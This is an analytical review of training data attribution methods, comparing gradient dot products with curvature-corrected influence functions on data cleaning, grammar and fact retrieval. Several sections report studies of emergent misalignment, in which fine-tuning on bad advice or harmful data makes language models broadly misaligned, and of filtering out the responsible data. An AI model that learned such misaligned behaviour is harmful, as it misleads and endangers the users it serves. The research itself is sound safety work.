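The strongest evidence for the plain dot product comes from data-cleaning tests. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called IP, for inner product, which is the dot product of a training example's gradient with the summed gradient of a validation set. IP is computed from the final model only.

They compared IP with several second-order methods, including LiSSA, the iterative calculation that Koh and Liang used, and EK-FAC, a more recent approximation that treats each layer separately. EK-FAC builds on K-FAC. For a layer with inputs a and output derivatives δ, K-FAC averages aaᵀ over the data to get a matrix A and δδᵀ to get a matrix D, then replaces the layer's gradient G with D⁻¹GA⁻¹, plus damping. If a and δ were independent, this would be exact for the matrix that K-FAC approximates, which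 is a version of the Hessian without negative eigenvalues. EK-FAC makes a further pass over the data to correct the estimated curvature along the directions that K-FAC finds.

The main experiment used a photo dataset with human labelling errors. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 classifier, removed the worst-scoring 5% of photos and retrained five times. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The last column also includes a set of animal photos and CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels.

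| Photos removed by | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100 | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 91.62 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.90 |
| LiSSA | 92.13 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 82.05 |
| EK-FAC | 91.76 | 83.25 | 59.91 | 81.26 |
| DataInf | 91.88 | 86.22 | 58.40 | 81.78 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | 90.48 | 85.18 | 56.47 | 80.07 |
| Self-influence, last checkpoint | 92.03 | 86.00 | 61.99 | 82.45 |
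| IP | 92.42 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 82.27 |
| IP Ensemble | 92.26 | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.93 |

IP did slightly better on average than LiSSA, EK-FAC and DataInf, although LiSSA beat it on two of the five datasets. The differences were even smaller on a vision transformer, where IP averaged 69.3 and the same three methods averaged between 68.9 and 69.1, and on an MLP-Mixer, where IP averaged 61.6 and the others between 61.4 and 61.7.

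The self-influence row makes comparisons of this kind hard to interpret. Self-influence ignores the validation set, yet on average it beat IP and the three second-order methods. Gradient length alone is evidently enough to do well on this test, so a correction that helps match training examples with a query can improve the results only a little.

Yang and colleagues explain IP's success differently. They argue that second-order methods often need so much damping that they become close to the dot product. They also argue that cleaning data mostly requires knowing whether an example helps or harms, and that the dot product reliably indicates this.

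Their experiments with synthetic data partly support this. In a logistic regression with 10 of 150 labels flipped, the dot products and influence scores were almost perfectly correlated. In a small network trained on 200 points in two half-moons, 20 of them mislabelled, the dot products separated clean points from mislabelled ones, but the influence scores did not. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the inverse Hessian.

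But the dot product doesn't always have the same sign as the influence function. In the earlier model with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and a query gradient of (1, 1), a training gradient of (1, −0.5) has a dot product of 0.5, but the influence function gives −4.9. Mislabelled examples may be an easy case, because their gradients often point strongly against those of correctly labelled examples from the same class.

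TracIn with several checkpoints did worst, and on average removing the photos it chose was worse than removing nothing. Yang and colleagues think that early checkpoints are a poor guide to an example's final value and that scores from different stages can cancel out. This seems to conflict with the original TracIn paper, where earlier checkpoints probably helped to find wrong labels. But that experiment used self-influence, whose terms are never negative and so can't cancel. Yang and colleagues also weighted all the checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate. Their results support the dot product at the end of training, but not TracIn as originally defined.

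IP Ensemble averages the scores from five copies of the final model, each with a random share of its parameters set to zero (dropout). This raised average accuracy by 0.7 points without any extra training. It isn't clear why it works. On each of the four datasets tested, the reported accuracies and standard deviations are the same for dropout rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. Zeroing half of a network's parameters should change its gradients drastically, so the dropout setting may not have had the intended effect.

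On CIFAR-10, IP's reported time was 0.03 seconds, compared with 8 to 23 seconds for the three second-order methods. These times exclude computing the gradients, which took about 65 seconds. If every method needs the same gradients, the second-order methods take only about 12% to 35% longer in total.

Yang and colleagues also combined scores for accuracy and fairness to choose fine-tuning data for RoBERTa on three language tasks. They measured fairness by whether the model's prediction stayed the same when the demographic details in a text changed. Removing the 5% of the data that IP Ensemble scored worst improved both accuracy and fairness on all three tasks, while LiSSA improved one but worsened the other on two of them.

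### Changing a fine-tuned model's behaviour

Gradient cosine has also performed about as well as EK-FAC in tests on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly on other subjects. In *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues traced such behaviour to particular fine-tuning examples. According to *Bergson*, filtering by their scores reduced misalignment as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same work as finding that scores computed with EK-FAC and with no curvature correction often matched.

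A year later, much of the same team published a fuller comparison, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another language model then rated about 45% of its answers to 44 test prompts as misaligned.

The query here is a tendency across many answers, not the loss on one example. To get a gradient for it, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and had the judge score them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for that prompt. This largely cancels out features that all the answers share, such as being in English. They compared the resulting gradient with each training example's gradient at the last checkpoint, using either cosine similarity or EK-FAC. They then retrained 12 models for each filtered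 dataset.

Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. The gap between these two rates was only slightly larger with EK-FAC than with the cosine, both on this dataset and on two others with bad advice about cars and education. Paulo and colleagues therefore used the cosine, which is much faster, for ten further models.

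This result is harder to dismiss than the one for mislabelled photos, because the cosine ignores gradient length, and training loss and example length both predicted an example's effect poorly. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each, groups with higher scores generally produced more misaligned models.

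They also mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, which let them compare how well each method identified bad advice with how much filtering by it changed the misalignment rate. Given one bad and one good example, WildGuard would rank the bad one higher 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. The examples that are easiest to recognise as bad are evidently not always the most harmful.

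Other behaviours have been much harder to change. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to reduce habits such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these, none of the attribution methods tried, including EK-FAC, did better than removing data at random, so a tie between first-order and second-order methods here means that both failed. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often.

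Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, similarly found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings. They give three reasons: approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Only the first is specific to second-order methods, so switching to a gradient dot product won't help if the third is the main problem.

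### Finding known sources in pretraining data

Retrieval tests can mislead because a text that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from. Park and colleagues showed this with a language model fine-tuned on short texts about known facts. They compared TRAK and TracIn with BM25, a search method that matches shared words and does not use the model. They scored each method by averaging one divided by the rank of the first text that states the fact, so a perfect score is 1. BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

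Then they removed the texts that each method ranked highest and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% when they removed TRAK's choices, and by less than half as much when they removed either BM25's choices or all the texts labelled as stating the facts. TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding texts that looked relevant, but better at finding texts that affected the model's accuracy.

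Sindlinger and colleagues designed a retrieval test that partly avoids this problem. They first check by retraining that the model learned a property from the texts they expect a method to find:

1. Choose a property, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", and remove every sentence with that property from the training data.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on what remains.
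3. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Check how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences for each item have the property.

They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For the largest grammar model, removing the sentences with "himself" and similar words lowered accuracy on test items about those words from 75% to 50%, the same as guessing.

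To isolate the grammar, they score each training sentence by its influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself". They compare GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC. GradSim is the cosine between projected gradients. TrackStar, from the earlier paper on fact tracing in pretraining, first corrects the gradients with a matrix much like C in TRAK, estimated from both training and query gradients.

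All three methods use the final checkpoint, project the gradients and scale them to length 1. The two second-order methods also multiply each gradient by H^(−1/2) before scaling, with different estimates of H. For a single query, multiplying and then scaling gives the same ranking as ℓ-relative influence. Because the methods share the other steps, the comparison isolates the effect of curvature correction unusually well.

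The table shows the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property, with an example | Test items | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself" | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity: "I'm not playing anymore" | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There" with quantifiers: "There are few cars" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
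| Question word order: "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC was best on all four properties, averaging 54%, while GradSim and TrackStar both averaged about 40%. Sindlinger and colleagues call GradSim consistently the weakest, but on question word order it found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar. The wrong curvature correction can therefore make the ranking worse.

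For facts, the ranking of the second-order methods changed. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind and GradSim weakest. Even the best results were modest, at 35% for the 5.6-billion-token model and 26% for another trained on Wikipedia. The facts were also harder to isolate. Removing sentences that mention both things a fact connects, such as Paris and France, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Only 52 facts in the first model and 261 in the second passed the retraining check.

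BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched K-FAC on question word order, so some of these properties are easy to find without using the model. The best gradient method beat BM25 on the other two grammatical properties and on facts.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model per setting, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The experiment also doesn't test TracIn itself, because GradSim leaves out the earlier checkpoints and the gradient lengths. By the end of pretraining, the learning rate had fallen to zero, and the model had seen most of its data long before. Scores from earlier checkpoints might have done better, or they might have added noise, as in the experiments on mislabelled photos. The experiment shows only that the cosine at the final checkpoint is a weak attribution method for pretraining data.

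### Why do the simple scores sometimes keep up?

Some of these comparisons change only the curvature correction, while others change several things at once.

| Comparison | Same checkpoints? | Same normalisation? |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK with and without C⁻¹ | yes | yes (none) |
| TRAK and TracIn | no | yes (none) |
| IP and LiSSA, EK-FAC or DataInf | yes | yes (none) |
| IP and TracIn | no | yes (none) |
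| Cosine and EK-FAC, for bad advice | yes | unclear |
| GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC | yes | yes (length 1) |

The comparisons that hold both equal still disagree, so differences in checkpoints and normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

Errors in the inverse Hessian are one possible reason for the ties. They would explain the half-moons result, and perhaps also why EK-FAC did worse than no cleaning on the photos with 40% wrong labels. But a rough inverse can be enough. In a smaller version of the grammar test, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC's cruder estimate of the curvature already clearly beat GradSim, and that EK-FAC's extra correction raised the average only from 55.9% to 56.1%.

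Heavy damping is a good explanation for DataInf, whose scores Wei and colleagues found to be close to dot products. It doesn't explain EK-FAC's results on the mislabelled photos. EK-FAC and IP led to accuracies three points apart on the noisiest dataset, so they must have removed quite different photos.

The formula for an example's accumulated effect predicts that curvature matters little in short training runs and more in long ones, which is consistent with the contrast between the bad-advice and pretraining results. One pass through the 5,900 bad-advice examples in batches of 16 takes about 370 steps, while the largest grammar model took at least 340,000. But the two experiments also differed in their models and research questions, so they don't isolate the effect of training length. Training length also can't explain the tie on mislabelled photos, since Yang and colleagues trained for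 100 epochs, or about 39,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

For the photos, the most likely explanation is the test itself, which rewards gradient length and agreement between labels. Summing the gradients of a whole validation set also averages out most of what is specific to any one query. A method needs that information to predict how a model's output on a single photo would change with different training data, and on this task removing the curvature correction from TRAK lowered its LDS by almost 90%.

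## What do language-model gradients treat as similar?

When two texts have similar gradients, training on one should lower the loss on the other, but we can't tell from this whether they share a topic, some wording, an answer format or the behaviour we want to explain. Xia and colleagues believe that LESS finds examples of the reasoning a task requires. For BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it mostly selected answers from a collection with worked reasoning, which fits this view. But such answers also share a format, so a method that matched only format could have selected much the same answers.

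### Why the form of an answer can dominate

A language model chooses from its whole vocabulary, so it has to learn what kind of answer to give before it can learn which answer is right. Suppose the right answer is always "yes" or "no", but at the start of fine-tuning the model gives each of these a probability of 0.02 and gives "Well" 0.96. With entries in the order "yes", "no", "Well", the error r is (−0.98, 0.02, 0.96) for an example labelled "yes" and (0.02, −0.98, 0.96) for one labelled "no". The cosine between these errors is 0.47, so if the two inputs have similar features, the examples are proponents of each other despite their opposite labels, because a training step on either one makes "Well" less likely. Once the model gives "yes" and "no" 0.49 each and "Well" 0.02, the cosine is almost −1.

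*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes this effect in real fine-tuning. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Shuffling the labels kept the form of the answers but removed their connection to the sentences. At the very start of fine-tuning, the gradient on the shuffled data had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the gradient on the original data.

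In longer texts, only a few tokens may carry the relevant content, and averaging the loss over all tokens dilutes their effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that the usual loss makes this worse. As in the derivation of TRAK, the loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right token, and the gradient of the log-odds doesn't. The low-loss penalty therefore also applies to tokens within a single text. A token in a well-learned fact might have p = 0.99 and a factor of 0.01, while an arbitrary name with p = 0.1 has a factor of 0.9.

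Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. Their queries used a phrasing that never appeared in the documents stating these facts. They also added distractors, which copied the query's phrasing but described irrelevant functions. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the top 50 results from the gradient dot product contained 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document raised this to 30%, using log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

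Their changes also helped in a retraining test on a separate collection of facts. Accuracy fell by 7% when they removed the texts that the dot product ranked highest, and by 23% when they removed the texts ranked highest with both changes to the score. Log-odds scores probably work because a token that the finished model has learned well had a much lower probability earlier in training, when the model was learning the fact. They do not describe the effect of a training step on the finished model, since a step on such a token would hardly change it.

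### Varying format and task separately

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested directly whether gradients follow the task or the answer format. They took five sets of questions, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code. They then rewrote each set in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

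- **Binary:** True/False and Yes/No.
- **Multiple choice:** options labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d.
- **Structured:** JSON, a data format in which the answer appears between braces.

This produced 35 datasets, so two datasets could share a task but not a format class, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues calculated gradients for 64 examples from each, using only the loss on the answer. They excluded the model's input and output embedding matrices so that shared vocabulary could not directly raise the similarity.

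For each pair of datasets A and B, they averaged the gradient cosine over all pairs of examples and divided it by √(c_A c_B), where c_A is the average cosine between different examples within A, and c_B is the same for B. If the average cosine is 0.04 between the datasets and 0.1 within each, the corrected value is 0.4. This value estimates how well the direction common to A's examples matches the direction common to B's, so individual examples from the two datasets can be much less similar than the value itself.

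Gradients from datasets with different tasks but the same format class had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, compared with about zero for datasets with the same task but different format classes. This pattern held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from the earliest pretraining checkpoints tested to the finished chat models.

This is strong evidence that format matters more than the general type of task, but weaker evidence about specific content. In six of the seven formats, the answer is only a label such as "B" or "True", so the loss comes from tokens that don't mention the subject. Two versions of a dataset contain the same questions, but only one in 64 of the averaged pairs compares a question with itself. The experiment therefore tests whether different mathematics problems have similar gradients, not whether gradients can connect two texts about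 the same fact.

Kim and colleagues also analysed the 5% of data that LESS had selected for three tests. None of the candidates came from the tests themselves, but each selection favoured the format of its test:

| Test | Format | Share of the selection, relative to all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | single letters | 3.7 times |
| BBH | worked reasoning | 2.4 times |
| TydiQA | short answers | 1.9 times |

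However, format can't be the only thing that affects which examples LESS selects. Single-letter examples made up 0.9% of the candidates, or about 2,400, and all of them would have fit in the 13,533 examples LESS selected for MMLU. Their share of that selection was 3.7 times as high, at about 3.3%, but this amounts to only about 450 examples. These counts are rough because the automatic format classifier agreed with human labels on only 27 of 30 examples.

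Kim and colleagues suggest converting all the candidates to one answer format before selection, or learning parameter weights that separate style from content, but they test neither.

### Rewording the query

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, made five versions of the validation questions for each task, with small changes in wording or layout but the same content. They used LESS to select 5% of the training data for each version, then measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 48% with Llama 2 7B and 40% with Qwen3 4B. For school mathematics with Qwen, it was 13%, which means that two selections shared less than a quarter of their examples on average. Some of this instability may have little to do with wording, because if many candidates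 have nearly equal scores, any small change to the query will reorder them.

Their method, CIGA, uses gradients from a single layer, chosen because its gradients are large but change little between versions of the same question. The chosen layer was always a middle one. CIGA then combines the gradient ranking with a ranking by ordinary text similarity. The overlap rose to 58% with Llama and 49% with Qwen, and most of the gain came from the choice of layer. Models trained on the data CIGA selected also scored slightly higher than models trained on data selected by LESS, by about 1.5 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. However, the wording of the query still has a large effect on which data CIGA selects.

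### Do different gradient scores agree?

If gradients mostly recorded superficial features, we might expect them to agree with simpler measures of text similarity. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 measures. Four used gradients: raw, scaled to length 1, adjusted for Adam or corrected for curvature. The others used the model's activations and attention patterns, separate text encoders, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and compared the measures on 1,000 documents per model and dataset, in three ways:

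- **Representational alignment** is high if two measures treat the same pairs of documents as similar.
- **Functional alignment** is the rank correlation between two measures' scores for the same query.
- **Cross-method predictability** is how often one measure's scores can predict which of two documents the other ranks higher.

The gradient scores had high representational alignment with one another but only moderate functional alignment. Functional alignment was negligible between the curvature-corrected scores and the other gradient scores. This is surprising because the correction uses the DataInf formula, and Wei and colleagues found that DataInf scores were very close to gradient dot products. Gradients agreed only weakly with hidden activations, text encoders and shared words on all three measures.

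Predictability between gradient methods was high even where the rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this may explain why methods with different rankings often perform similarly in practice. But high predictability doesn't mean that one score can replace the other, because their test fits a separate weight for each query and this weight can be negative. Two exactly opposite rankings therefore count as perfectly predictable. If two methods put 75% of document pairs in the same order for half of the queries and 25% for the other half, their average rank correlation is zero, but the predictability is 75%.

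The study also included no retraining on filtered data, so it doesn't show whether methods that agree have similar effects on a model. The retraining experiments in the previous section gave mixed evidence on this.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the closest matches for a selection of documents. For one coding problem, the raw gradients matched answers that consisted only of a code block, most of them irrelevant to the problem. For one mathematics problem, they matched solutions that were broken into subproblems in the same way. For a question about a passage that didn't contain the answer, all the matches also reported missing information. Other matches paired refusals of harmful requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff. These last two cases involve more than layout, since a user might well want to trace why a model refuses a request or admits ignorance.

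### Using a trait as the query

If we use a malicious answer as the query to find which data made a model malicious, the gradient also depends on the answer's subject and wording. *Concept Influence* replaces the query's loss with a direction v that represents the trait in one layer's activations. We can find such a direction by, for example, subtracting the average activations for ordinary answers from the average for malicious ones, which cancels much of what the two sets share.

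Let a' be the layer's activations on the query. The strength of the trait is v·a', and the influence of a training example on it is

−∇(v·a')·H⁻¹g

The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against g, so a positive score means that the example strengthens the trait. The paper simplifies this score in several steps (its own formulas leave out the minus sign):

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which gives −∇(v·a')·g.
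2. Apply the chain rule. Let J and J' be the matrices of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, for the training example and the query. If δ is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the activations, the score is −v·(J'Jᵀ)δ.
3. Replace J'Jᵀ with the identity as well, which leaves −v·δ. The query has now disappeared, and the score measures whether lowering the training loss would push the activations towards v.
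4. Replace −δ with the difference between the activations on the training response, a, and those on the response the model would write itself, a_own. This gives v·(a − a_own), called the projection difference.
5. Leave out the model's own response. This gives v·a, called the vector filter.

The later steps are hard to justify mathematically, although the paper calls the results first-order approximations. There is no general reason for J'Jᵀ, a matrix version of the tangent kernel, to be close to the identity. The last step also removes useful information. If a training response scores 5 along v and the model's own response scores 4.9, the model has little left to learn from it. The vector filter still ranks it above a response that scores 3 where the model's own scores 0.5.

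The vector filter and projection difference are much faster than full Concept Influence. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with full Concept Influence. The last figure excludes the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian, which full Concept Influence also requires.

For the removal tests, the researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. The researchers then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. With Qwen2.5 7B, selecting examples by Concept Influence changed this rating more effectively than selecting them by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The correlation between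 the two methods' scores was only about 0.4 on three of the datasets, so the choice of query strongly affects the scores.

The versions that need less compute outperformed influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. On incorrect mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This makes sense, because a wrong sum doesn't look malicious, even if training on it changes how the model behaves elsewhere.

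On a real collection of conversations, however, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8.

### Is a match in form a mistake?

One reply to these criticisms is that form is part of what a model learns. If a test requires single-letter answers, an example that teaches the model to give them lowers the test loss, so the gradient correctly assigns it credit. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the right format often improves test scores, but they object to interpreting the match as evidence of shared skills.

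The form of training data can also affect more of a model's behaviour than the format of its answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains and domination did not make models broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses that a language model wrote from the same content did. The two datasets differed in both structure and authorship, so we don't know which mattered, but an attribution method based only on topic would not distinguish them.

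Gradients also reflect more than a text's form. All the bad-advice examples that Paulo and colleagues studied had the same basic format, yet gradient scores predicted which ones would make a model most misaligned. The rankings varied between models trained on exactly the same texts. For career and education advice, some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores, while separate runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. It is still unclear what made an example influential. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these qualities changed the models less than selecting it by influence.

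A training example that matches the query only in form can therefore be a correct attribution but a poor explanation. Someone who asks why the model answered B instead of C already knows that it answers with letters, so an example that shares only that format doesn't explain the choice.

To answer that person's question, we can use a contrast as the query, meaning the loss on one answer minus the loss on another with the same form. In the first example, subtracting the error for "no" from the error for "yes" gives (−1, 1, 0), so the entry for "Well" cancels. The dot product of this contrast with a training example's error is 1 if the example is labelled "yes" and −1 if it is labelled "no". Without the contrast, a "yes" query has dot products of 1.88 and 0.88 with the same two errors, so both examples look helpful. Sindlinger and colleagues used this kind of contrast to isolate grammar in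 their GPT-2 experiments.

We can also design the training data to show whether a method follows style or content. Bergson's *Experiment Walkthroughs* describe a test in which the training data never contains the query's fact in the query's style, so any training example that matches the query's style states a different fact.
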